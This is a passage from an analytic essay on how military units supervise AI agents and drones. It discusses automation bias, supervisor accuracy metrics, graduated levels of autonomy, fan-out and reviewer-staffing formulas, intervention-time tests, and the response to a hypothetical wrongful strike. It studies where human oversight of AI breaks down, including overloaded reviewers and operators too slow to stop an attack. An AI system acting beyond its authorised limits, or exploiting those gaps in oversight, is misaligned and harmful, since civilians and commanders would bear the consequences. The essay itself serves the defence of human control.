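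An older survey found a gap of this kind among US officers. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the Army and Naval war colleges to rate their trust in, and support for, AI in different scenarios (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, 2023). They supported AI that made tactical decisions under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they don't favor. The sample did not represent the whole military, the scenarios were hypothetical, and the AI that officers had in mind was much weaker than today's. Still, the survey suggests that a commander can't learn how his supervisors will behave by asking whether they trust the unit.

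### Two friendly aircraft and an airliner

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defense units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot's computers track and classify objects in the sky, and they misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had very little time to decide whether to fire, and if the missile had been real, hesitating could have killed them.

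Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its "identification friend or foe" system, which is supposed to recognize friendly aircraft. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice favored the automated settings, which made the cascade more likely.

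The crews' reliance on the machine was misplaced, but it was partly the Army's choice. Telling an operator to be skeptical does little good if her unit's procedure is to accept the computer's classification. In *Trust in AI*, a British study of military command, Balis and O'Neill (2022) considered the organization the most difficult and arguably the most critical part of building appropriate trust. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend changing training, design and processes to reduce automation bias.

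The best-known case of disuse is from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own mistaken judgment. Other accounts claim only that the system's data showed the plane climbing while sailors reported it descending. In both versions, the crew would have done better to trust the system.

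People also make such mistakes without a machine's advice. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), at the Army Research Laboratory, describe how an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit at Nasiriyah in 2003 after units misunderstood one another over the radio. A commander should therefore judge an AI unit's errors against those his own soldiers would make in the same conditions.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

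Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments in 2022, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

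People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance that someone changed an answer after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those in the middle, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who got every practice round wrong also changed their answers after AI advice more often than those with perfect practice scores, at more than 25 percent of the time compared with 18 percent.

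These figures measure reliance, and only some of that reliance was a mistake, because a good supervisor should switch to correct advice. The participants were also civilians who knew that no real aircraft was at risk, and in 2022 few of them had ever used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

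| Measure | Cadets | Public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
| Average score for trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

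The cadets' trust scores were almost the same as the public's, but they followed wrong advice less than half as often. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the description of the testing made almost no difference in the young public sample. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

The last row of the table probably greatly overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that cadets reject good advice as often as civilians do, and they say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets in five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds, gives roughly 519 trials with advice, which is almost exactly the 516 they counted. Their count therefore probably includes many trials in which the cadet was already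 right and had no reason to switch.

The result on wrong advice is stronger, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets also knew more about AI, took the test three years later, and had chosen a military career. Comparing cadets before and after a course would give better evidence. The experiment also couldn't measure failures to act when no alarm sounds, which are especially dangerous for someone watching a quiet river.

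Neither experiment tested people who had worked with the same system for months, and a ten-round survey can't reproduce the boredom of a long watch. In the War College game of July 2025, a player deferred to an AI plan he knew was flawed. That game was closer to staff work, but it involved only one team. A brigade that keeps the right records will learn more about its own supervisors from them than from these studies.

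### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the drones' software correctly classifies 95 percent of targets and 95 percent of other objects. If 2 percent of the objects it classifies are targets, a supervisor should expect only about 28 percent of its alarms to be correct.

Out of 10,000 objects, 200 are targets and 9,800 are not. The software raises an alarm for 190 of the targets. It also raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the other objects, which is 490. That makes 680 alarms, of which 190 are correct:

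(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

The same software becomes much more believable when targets are common.

| Share of objects that are targets | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

This arithmetic also applies to the Patriot accidents. The coalition flew many aircraft over Iraq, while Iraqi aircraft barely flew, so an object in the sky was far more likely to be friendly than hostile. Even a good classifier would have produced many false alarms for each real threat.

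A supervisor who expects 95 percent of alarms to be right will rely on them too much at first. After a few nights in which seven out of ten are false, she may start ignoring them all. The brigade can prevent both mistakes by telling her before the watch that about three alarms in ten will be real and that her job is to check each one. Checking takes a minute, so a 28 percent chance that an alarm is real justifies checking it but is far too low to justify an attack.

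A second sensor helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If a heat-sensing camera is also 95 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the first camera's, about 88 percent of the alarms both cameras raise will be correct.

When the software doesn't flag an object, it is usually right. It leaves 9,320 of the 10,000 objects unflagged, and only ten of those are targets. But those ten are one in 20 of all the targets, and missing even one is serious because it could be the tank that crosses.

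### What a 97 percent agreement rate hides

A commander might check the people supervising an AI agent by counting how often they accept its recommendations. Suppose a planning agent makes 200 recommendations in a month, 180 of them right and 20 wrong. One supervisor accepts 175 of the right ones and 19 of the wrong ones. She agrees with the agent 97 percent of the time, so it looks as if they work well together.

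She catches one of the agent's 20 errors but also rejects five of its good recommendations. If each rejection reverses the outcome, 176 of the 200 decisions end up right, compared with the 180 the agent would have got right without her.

A second supervisor accepts 170 of the right recommendations and five of the wrong ones. Her agreement rate is lower, at 87.5 percent, but 185 of her decisions end up right. The difference shows up only when the brigade calculates two rates for each person:

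| | Accepts right recommendations | Accepts wrong recommendations | Agrees with the agent | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 97% | 95% | 97% | 88% |
| Second supervisor | 94% | 25% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

The gap between the first two columns measures how well a supervisor distinguishes good advice from bad. The first supervisor's gap is only two percentage points, so the commander learns almost nothing from her approval. He should worry just as much about a supervisor who accepts 40 percent of the good advice and 40 percent of the bad.

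To calculate these rates, someone has to find out later which recommendations were wrong, which for the invented unit means reviewing the recordings. Errors are rare, so a month of real work may include too few of them to judge anyone. Trainers can solve this by putting known errors into practice sessions, but they should not do so during a real watch, when a false report could send soldiers to the wrong place.

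### What should trust rest on?

The simplest approach is to match trust in a system to its measured reliability in tests and past use. This works well for tasks whose answers someone can check, such as deciding whether an object is a tank.

The most interesting objection, which Pfaff cites from John Zerilli and colleagues, is that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose their skills. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that supports part of this. People made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

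A more reliable system can still be safer, even if its supervisor is less alert. If a system makes ten errors in 100 recommendations and an alert supervisor catches eight, two get through. If a better system makes one error and a bored supervisor misses it, only one gets through. But if fog raises the better system's errors to ten and the supervisor is too out of practice to catch any, all ten get through. The answer is to keep the reliable system and make supervisors practice catching its errors.

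Pfaff also argues that reliability tests help least when AI predicts the future. A plan can fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to its logic. Parts of a plan can still be tested, however. For example, anyone can check whether the agent's plan for the river kept four drones over the ford, even though there is no way to measure whether that plan was the best possible.

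**Operators' experience.** Plummer (2025) argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that the judgment of the people who use an AI system should be the decisive standard for trusting it. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, mentions radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He thinks engineers would choose AI that is secure but brittle, and lawyers would choose AI that makes it easy to assign blame. He proposes that Congress require an operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production or operational use.

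However, operators may like a system for bad reasons. Pfaff (2026) warns in *Fighting with Data* that people can reinforce their own biases when they judge AI by how well its output matches their experience. An intelligence officer who expects an attack from the east will find a system very convincing if it predicts one. Operators also can't learn much about rare failures from a few weeks of good performance.

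Plummer can reply that he doesn't propose to measure trust by enthusiasm. His questions include whether the system works with poor communications, reduces mental effort, and fails gracefully, and testers can measure all of these with ordinary soldiers. Read this way, he is proposing better tests with the right people, which is more convincing than the claim that warfighters should decide.

Seeing why an agent made a recommendation might help a supervisor tell good recommendations from bad, but Wood doubts that explanations can do this alone. A system that explains itself may be just as hard to understand as one that doesn't, and a misleading explanation can damage trust more than no explanation. Kahn and colleagues add that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

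Some explanations avoid this problem by giving people something to check. If the agent reports only "high confidence of hostile armor," the supervisor has to take the claim on trust. A picture with the vehicle outlined, along with its location and the time, lets her check for herself. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify the output independently. But verification takes time, and supervisors have the least time when an error would do the most harm.

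**Cognitive fit.** Pfaff would shift attention from the AI model to the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures, and ask how well it suits the surroundings in which it has to work. He divides this "cognitive fit" into three parts:

- Representational fit: whether the system finds and presents the relevant information accurately and clearly, without overloading people.
- Inferential fit: whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and help someone decide what to do.
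- Adaptive fit: whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback improves the next round.

*Fighting with Data* describes a hypothetical model that flags an unusual spread of armored vehicles in a valley. The soldiers think the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defenses. They adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either explanation, and it updates its analysis as evidence comes in. An accuracy score for the original alert would not measure the value of this process.

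Good fit is difficult to tell from good luck. If the enemy surprises the brigade, the arrangement may have suited the situation badly, or the enemy may have been clever. Pfaff compares the standard to that of a predator, which only has to catch enough prey to survive, but a brigade guarding one ford may not get a second chance. *From Reliability to Fit* also gives no threshold at which a commander should stop relying on a system.

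The best reply is to judge fit by what happens before the outcome. An observer can see whether the map left out something the scouts knew, whether the staff considered more than one explanation, and whether anyone changed the plan when new evidence contradicted it. Pfaff presents his framework as a complement to reliability and experience, and it is most useful in that role, because good teamwork can't make up for a brigade's cameras failing to recognize tanks.

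**Humans as handlers.** Wood proposes that people treat opaque AI systems somewhat as handlers treat military dogs. A handler can't know what a dog is thinking, but after long training together he can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood argues that this kind of trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave that way.

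The handlers would start working with the system while engineers are still training it. They would learn what data it uses and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when conditions made it unsafe to use. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. For the invented unit, the four supervisors would spend weeks with the agent before deployment, feeding it decoys and bad maps.

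Wood acknowledges that the comparison between AI systems and dogs fails in several ways. An error in networked AI can spread across many machines, while a dog's mistake doesn't usually spread to other dogs. Handlers also have to look for different signs of trouble, because an AI system's mistakes may come from jamming or corrupted data rather than fear or frenzy. Soldiers can also become too attached to their robots. Wood mentions a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine gun fire to recover one. He suggests that handlers could bond with the software and treat the vehicle that carries it as expendable.

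Updates create a harder problem because a new version of the planning agent, unlike a familiar dog, may behave differently in ways that a handler's instincts miss. Her confidence could be most misleading just after an update, when she feels that she knows the system well. Wood would presumably reply that handlers should take part in retraining, which helps if updates are rare and local. It would be hard if one team retrains an agent every month for dozens of brigades, though each unit's handlers could still spend a day trying to break the new version before they use it.

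These positions conflict less if each is used for a different purpose. For the invented unit, measured reliability should set the upper limit on what the agent may do alone. The supervisors' experience should be enough to lower that limit on a particular night, because they may notice trouble that no test covered. Their experience should not be enough to raise the limit, because a supervisor who relies too much on the agent also feels confident. Explanations help a supervisor check individual reports, and cognitive fit gives the commander a way to judge the planning work that reliability scores don't measure.

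### Widening and narrowing the unit's freedom

Commanders already give a new lieutenant more freedom as he proves himself. Madison and colleagues describe how briefings such as the back brief build trust before a mission. But with an AI unit, the commander also has to compare the briefing with what the unit then does.

The brigade could define three levels of freedom for moving the camera drones:

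| Level | What the agent may do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose each move | Approves or rejects it |
| 2 | Move drones after a 30-second delay | Can stop the move during the delay |
| 3 | Move drones at once within the limits of the order | Reviews a sample afterwards and can halt the unit |

At every level, a supervisor still selects the targets for armed drones, because a good record can't replace the approval that Directive 3000.09 requires. The second level is a safeguard only if the supervisor has time to check each move.

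The brigade would then change levels as follows:

1. **Separate the tasks and conditions in advance.** Following a truck and covering a gap over the ford get separate records, and so do dry and wet nights. Deciding this beforehand stops anyone from explaining away bad results later.
2. **Start at the first level.** The unit's certificate shows which tasks it may attempt at all, but the brigade still has to see how it performs on this river.
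3. **Record both judgments.** The log shows what the agent proposed, what the supervisor decided, the weather and the software version. For a sample of cases, the supervisor writes down her own choice before she sees the agent's.
4. **Review the recordings the next day.** The reviewer should not know what the agent proposed until he has decided what the drones should have done.
5. **Widen slowly.** The commander raises one task by one level after a set number of sound decisions, spread over several nights. He never goes beyond what the certificate and the approvals allow.
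6. **Narrow quickly.** Any supervisor can return a task to the first level if the agent makes a serious error, the weather falls outside its record, the enemy tries something new, or she can't make sense of its behavior. A software update returns every task it could affect to the first level.
7. **Find the cause before restoring freedom.** If a loose battery caused the error, a repair may be enough. If the agent misread the order, the brigade should change the order and start a new count.

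The commander has to define carefully what counts as a serious error. If any mistake at all sends the unit back to the first level, even an excellent agent will rarely get past that level, and the brigade's own procedures will cause disuse. Leaving the ford uncovered should count as serious, but sending a drone by a slightly longer route should not.

Suppose the brigade commander requires 59 sound decisions in a row before he widens a task. Over ten nights, the agent proposes 70 moves to cover gaps over the ford. All 62 proposals on dry nights are sound, but four of the eight on wet nights would have left part of the river unwatched. The commander moves the task to the second level for dry nights and keeps it at the first for wet ones.

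The log also shows that the supervisors approved three of the four bad proposals. Keeping the agent at the first level in the rain will therefore do little to protect the brigade until the supervisors get better at spotting its mistakes. Before the next wet night, the commander has them practice on recordings from rainy watches, with the four errors mixed among sound proposals.

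## Setting how many AI systems one person supervises

Practice won't help a supervisor much if she has more drones than she can watch. Span of control is the number of subordinates or units that one person directs. An infantry platoon leader usually directs four squads and leaves each squad leader to direct two teams, so he doesn't have to follow about 40 soldiers individually. This span stays small because each subordinate needs orders, sends reports and may run into trouble at the same time as the others.

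Drones need attention for the same reasons, but how much they need depends on their software, the weather and the enemy's actions. The right number of drones per supervisor can therefore change after a software update or at any hour.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can run "fan-out". It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it to measure a robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to acceptable performance. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

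systems per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other drones a supervisor can help while one drone flies by itself, and the 1 adds that drone.

Suppose each drone in the invented unit can fly for 120 seconds before it needs help, and each intervention takes 20 seconds. One person can then handle 120 / 20 + 1 = 7 drones, so 24 drones need four supervisors. If jamming forces supervisors to repeat commands and doubles each intervention to 40 seconds, one person can handle four drones and the unit needs six supervisors. Jamming would probably also shorten the time a drone can fly without help. If that time fell to 60 seconds, one person could handle only two drones and the unit would need 12 supervisors.

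These figures assume that all 24 drones are in the air. On an ordinary night, the charging cycle allows only eight to fly at once, so two supervisors can manage them while the other two sleep during the ten-hour watch.

Even so, the formula gives a maximum, not a comfortable workload. A supervisor with seven drones spends all of every 140 seconds on interventions. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four drones would keep her busy 57 percent of the time, and five would keep her busy just over 70 percent. During jamming, three drones would keep her busy 75 percent of the time. Eight airborne drones would then need all four supervisors, each handling two, which would leave no one free to sleep. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who studied several operators sharing a group of robots, also found evidence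 that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

The formula needs accurate times, and neglect time is hard to measure. In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results were much longer than the times they saw in actual use, because people redirected robots before the robots reached an obstacle and gave them shorter tasks when they didn't trust them with longer ones. A brigade should therefore time its own supervisors at work rather than rely on a supplier's figure for how long a drone can fly unaided.

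Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. If the 20 seconds came from a trial with three drones, interaction time with seven might be 30 seconds, which would reduce the maximum to five drones.

### Waiting time and simultaneous failures

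A drone that needs help may have to wait because its supervisor is busy or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

systems per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the invented unit's drones wait an average of 20 seconds, one supervisor can handle four of them instead of seven, even without jamming.

To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defenses. Each participant used one of four versions of the planning software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. In the busier sessions, including waiting time in the calculation cut the predicted capacity by 36 to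 67 percent, depending on the software version. The same cuts would reduce the invented unit's seven drones per person to between two and four.

Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them, even in the most automated version, where predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent. Another version warned operators of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but some became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, but they suggest that a brigade might gain more from a clear alert when a drone needs help than from an extra supervisor.

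Even with an average waiting time added, the formula treats the drones' problems as independent and spread out over time, which is its biggest weakness. If a jammer affects seven drones at once and each needs 20 seconds of help, the last one waits two minutes, or four minutes if each needs 40 seconds. Fog or a faulty update could also affect all the drones at once, because they use the same software.

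Hiring enough people for that moment would mean nearly one supervisor per drone, which defeats the purpose of the unit. It is better to let a supervisor command a whole group at once, with an order such as "climb to 100 meters", and to give each drone a safe default for when nobody answers. Under the ninth paragraph of the invented order, for example, a drone returns home after it loses its link.

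### Evidence from swarm trials

The most ambitious field evidence comes from OFFSET, a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program in which teams tested swarms of ground and air robots in mock towns at Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of their team's two swarm commanders, who took turns running the swarm in the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but they still completed their missions. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the overload lasted only a few minutes at a time.

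One person could direct 100 robots because she gave orders to groups of them. Adams compares the swarm commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. A single play might send 20 robots to surround a building. For a swarm like this, the number of plays running at once is a better guide to workload than the number of robots.

The result is encouraging, but both commanders had trained on the system and belonged to the team that built it, and some missions included simulated vehicles. Completing a mission also doesn't prove that the commander would have noticed one robot doing something dangerous, which is what a brigade with armed drones would most want to know.

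Saying that one person supervises a swarm can also leave out the people who help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the work among five roles. Its commander planned the mission, and an operator directed the swarm with help from a "swarm health engineer", a field operations officer and support staff. The invented unit's four supervisors would also need someone else to change batteries and repair drones.

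The OFFSET result also looks very different from the July 2024 exercise, in which a cavalry platoon used two control vehicles for four robots and wanted a third vehicle. The most likely explanation is that each of the platoon's robots needed much more attention. A brigade told that one person can run 100 robots should ask how long each robot can work alone.

There is little newer evidence. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how sudden changes in the size of a swarm affect operators. In an online study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its color and rate their workload. After a small decrease in the number of drones, they tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same, as if the strain of the larger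 swarm had lingered. After a small increase, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one. Accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight and improved when it dropped by eight.

The participants weren't soldiers, and software could do the job of spotting a missing drone. Still, the result suggests an easy precaution for shift changes. A supervisor could take over a colleague's drones two at a time, starting before the colleague leaves.

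Better evidence may come from Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project on drone swarms. The department chose 25 companies in the spring for the project's second round, Crucible 2 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). The published results would be far more useful to brigades if they included the number of operators, their workload and the mistakes they missed, rather than just a count of drones.

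### Reviewing proposals from software agents

The number of software agents one person can supervise usually depends on how long that person takes to review what the agents propose. Software agents don't drift off course or run out of battery, and a headquarters can run hundreds of copies of one, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many people the headquarters needs.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that help commanders choose targets and manage battles. The Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". It also states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

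But producing an option in seconds doesn't make it any faster to check. A reviewer may have to compare two images, look for a school nearby and find out whether friendly troops have moved. The number of people on duty at any moment should be at least:

reviewers = proposals per hour × minutes per review / (60 × share of time spent reviewing)

If a headquarters receives 60 proposals an hour and each takes five minutes to review, five people would have to review without a pause. If they spend 70 percent of their time on reviews, the headquarters needs eight reviewers.

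Real operations give some idea of the possible rates. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that US strikes on Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The number of proposals was probably higher, since planners reject some. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put the capacity of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, at 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. He was speaking at a conference held by Palantir, Maven's main contractor, and the military may use Maven at a lower rate.

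| Proposals | Reviewers on duty at 1 minute each | At 5 minutes each | At 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 a day | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 60 an hour | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| 1,000 an hour | 24 | 120 | 358 |

The same article reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each one and no breaks. The article does not suggest that the corps works at this rate, but a headquarters could approach it by adding agents without adding reviewers.

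Too few reviewers create a backlog. Three people who take five minutes per review can clear 36 proposals an hour. If 60 arrive each hour, 48 are waiting after two hours, and a new one would wait 80 minutes. By then, a truck in the image has probably driven away. Cutting each review to three minutes would let the reviewers keep up, but automation bias makes the shorter reviews seem safer than they are.

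A commander can avoid this by setting the review time first and then limiting how many proposals the agents may send. The agents could rank their proposals, send the top ones and hold back the rest. This is risky because reviewers don't see the proposals held back, so someone should regularly check a sample of those. Reviewers could check only a sample of low-risk proposals, such as moving a camera drone, but they should not rely on sampling for targets.

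Someone also has to supervise the agents themselves. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes a defense intelligence official outside the Agent Network program who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge. If each section of a headquarters builds its own agents, two could send the same target to different reviewers, or one could use another's mistake as evidence.

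The invented unit faces both limits at once. Its two supervisors on duty handle four drones each, which keeps them busy 57 percent of the time. If the planning agent also sends each supervisor 15 proposals an hour, and each proposal takes a minute to review, their workload rises to 82 percent. The brigade would then need a third supervisor on duty, even though it has no more drones.

### Can the supervisor still step in?

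A supervisor with a manageable workload may still be too slow to stop a particular action. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that a system should warn people of an anomaly in time "to enable response before consequence". A brigade can turn this into a test:

detection time + decision time + transmission time < time left to stop the action

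Detection lasts until the supervisor notices the problem, decision until she chooses what to do, and transmission until the drone receives her command. In the invented order a supervisor selects every target, but she may still need to call off an attack if, for example, the vehicle's crew climbs out to surrender. Suppose an armed drone approaches the vehicle at 20 meters per second and can break off until the last moment:

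| Situation | Detection | Decision | Transmission | Total | Time left | Can she stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone is 600 meters away | 5 s | 8 s | 2 s | 15 s | 30 s | Yes |
| Same, but she is helping another drone for 20 seconds | 25 s | 8 s | 2 s | 35 s | 30 s | No |
| Same, but jamming slows the radio | 5 s | 8 s | 20 s | 33 s | 30 s | No |
| Drone is 200 meters away | 5 s | 8 s | 2 s | 15 s | 10 s | No |

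Trainers should measure these times while the supervisor handles her normal number of drones, because a test with one drone leaves out the time each drone waits while she attends to the others. They should also use her slow responses rather than her average, because a supervisor who is fast enough nine times in ten will fail to stop one bad attack in ten.

A slow radio link can be more dangerous than a lost one. Under the invented order, a drone that loses its link breaks off, but a drone on a slow link keeps going and receives the command to stop too late. The drones should therefore check the time stamp on each signal from the supervisor and break off if the newest signal is more than, say, five seconds old.

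Other changes can give her more time. The drone could circle at 600 meters until she confirms the attack a second time, or she could supervise fewer drones while an attack is under way. With a second confirmation, the brigade loses a target if she answers slowly, instead of making a wrong attack.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. According to Madison and colleagues, debates about human control commonly assume that pressing a button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not count as acceptable control.

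### When judgment moves into the order and the design

If nobody can step in before an action is over, people can influence it only beforehand, when they design the system, approve it and write its orders. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe this shift in Synthesized Command and Control, the same model for which they later proposed weighting an agent's behavior. The views are their own and not the National Defense University's. The model has five levels, here with examples from the invented unit:

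| Level of autonomy | Human role in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Decides directly | Software outlines a vehicle, and a supervisor judges what it is |
| 2. Advisory | Decides among options that AI has shaped | The agent ranks three ways to cover the ford |
| 3. Supervisory | Watches and can intervene | The agent moves camera drones after a 30-second delay |
| 4. Conditional | Designs and authorizes in advance | Approved armed drones select armored vehicles at the ford for two hours |
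| 5. High autonomy | Sets strategy and limits, away from the moment of action | The agent chooses its own missions along the whole river for a week |

Annett and Giordano think, as they do in their later essay, that AI narrows people's choices well before the fourth level. They argue that risk grows when people disengage, not simply because autonomy increases. They would adjust the level to the mission, require human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, and keep auditable logs. The intervention test helps place a system on this scale. If a system is classified at the third level but its supervisor can't act in time, it is operating at the fourth.

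One objection to the model is that it makes "meaningful" involvement too easy to claim. Annett and Giordano define it as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Under that definition, an official who approved a design a year ago could count as meaningfully involved in a strike he never heard about. Their stricter 2025 essay called for immediate human evaluation and approval of target designation and engagement, which would rule out the fourth level for weapons. They may intend the levels only as a description of where autonomy leads, but a program office could easily read them as permission to go there. The April 2026 targeting doctrine, which predicts that AI will initiate actions while humans monitor, makes that reading more likely.

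Human checkpoints take time in a fight where seconds matter. Annett and Giordano acknowledge the delay but argue that it allows better discernment, because only humans can assess proportionality and the risk to civilians. Their answer is convincing when the target is a truck that will still be at the ford in a minute, but not when a missile will hit in five seconds. The delay also helps only if someone uses it to think about the proposal, and no one does that while it waits 80 minutes in a queue.

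Any arrangement of this kind faces a moral objection. Madison and colleagues report the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross that killing should involve human intent and not be reduced to an algorithmic process. A commander who authorizes attacks on armored vehicles for two hours intends such attacks in general but not any particular one. The disagreement is about whether that general intention is enough. Artillery commanders also fire on areas without knowing exactly who is there, but they know when they are firing.

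The model's practical weakness is that Annett and Giordano don't specify the thresholds for their checkpoints. Checkpoints also need staff. If a checkpoint holds 60 decisions an hour for review and each review takes five minutes, it needs eight people, the same as any other queue of that size.

The brigade commander can still use the idea without adopting the whole model. Before the watch begins, he can go through the order with the supervisors and mark every action they would be too slow to stop. He can then add a delay to each one, narrow the area where it is allowed, or forbid it, because it will be too late to correct the order during the watch.

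## Answering for an AI unit that fails

At 3:10 a.m., the invented unit's planning agent reports an armored vehicle entering the ford from the east. A supervisor looks at the outlined shape on her screen and selects it as a target, and an armed drone destroys it. A few minutes later, the infantry company on the near bank radios that the vehicle was a farm tractor pulling a covered trailer. Two civilians are dead and a third is wounded. The brigade had installed new vision software two days earlier.

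The brigade now has to prevent another such strike and help others find out who should answer for this one. These jobs can conflict, because the quickest way to make a computer system safe is often to wipe it, which destroys the evidence.

### Stopping one unit or all of them

The supervisor immediately halts every attack, which she can do without anyone's approval. The armed drones lock their weapons and fly home, and she asks the infantry company to treat the wounded man. She shouldn't ground the whole unit, because the enemy may still try to cross. The 12 camera drones can keep watching if people check the video and ignore the software's labels. But the unit can keep only three of them over the river at a time, one fewer than the order requires at the ford, so the brigade also sends scouts.

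The planning agent's computer should stay on for now. Its working memory may hold the only record of what the agent was doing at ten past three, and cutting the power could erase it. A technician can disconnect the computer from the drones instead.

Copies of a model can fail together, so when one unit fails, the Army's certifying official has to decide whether other units must stop too. Suppose 40 units use the new version and each attacks five vehicles a night. If a software fault sends one attack in 100 against the wrong vehicle, the units will average 40 × 5 × 0.01 = 2 wrong attacks a night. Even with only a one-in-four chance that the shared software caused the strike, the official should expect about one more wrong attack every two nights until she acts.

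Stopping every unit would leave forty brigades without armed drones in the middle of a war, and an enemy who learned the rule could stage a mistake at one river to ground drones everywhere. The best decision is probably to suspend, within the hour, only the attacks that rely on the new version. The official would let the camera drones fly and allow units to go back to the previous version if their old certificates still apply. If the cause turns out to be a cracked lens on one drone, she can lift the suspension the same day.

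### Preserving the records and investigating

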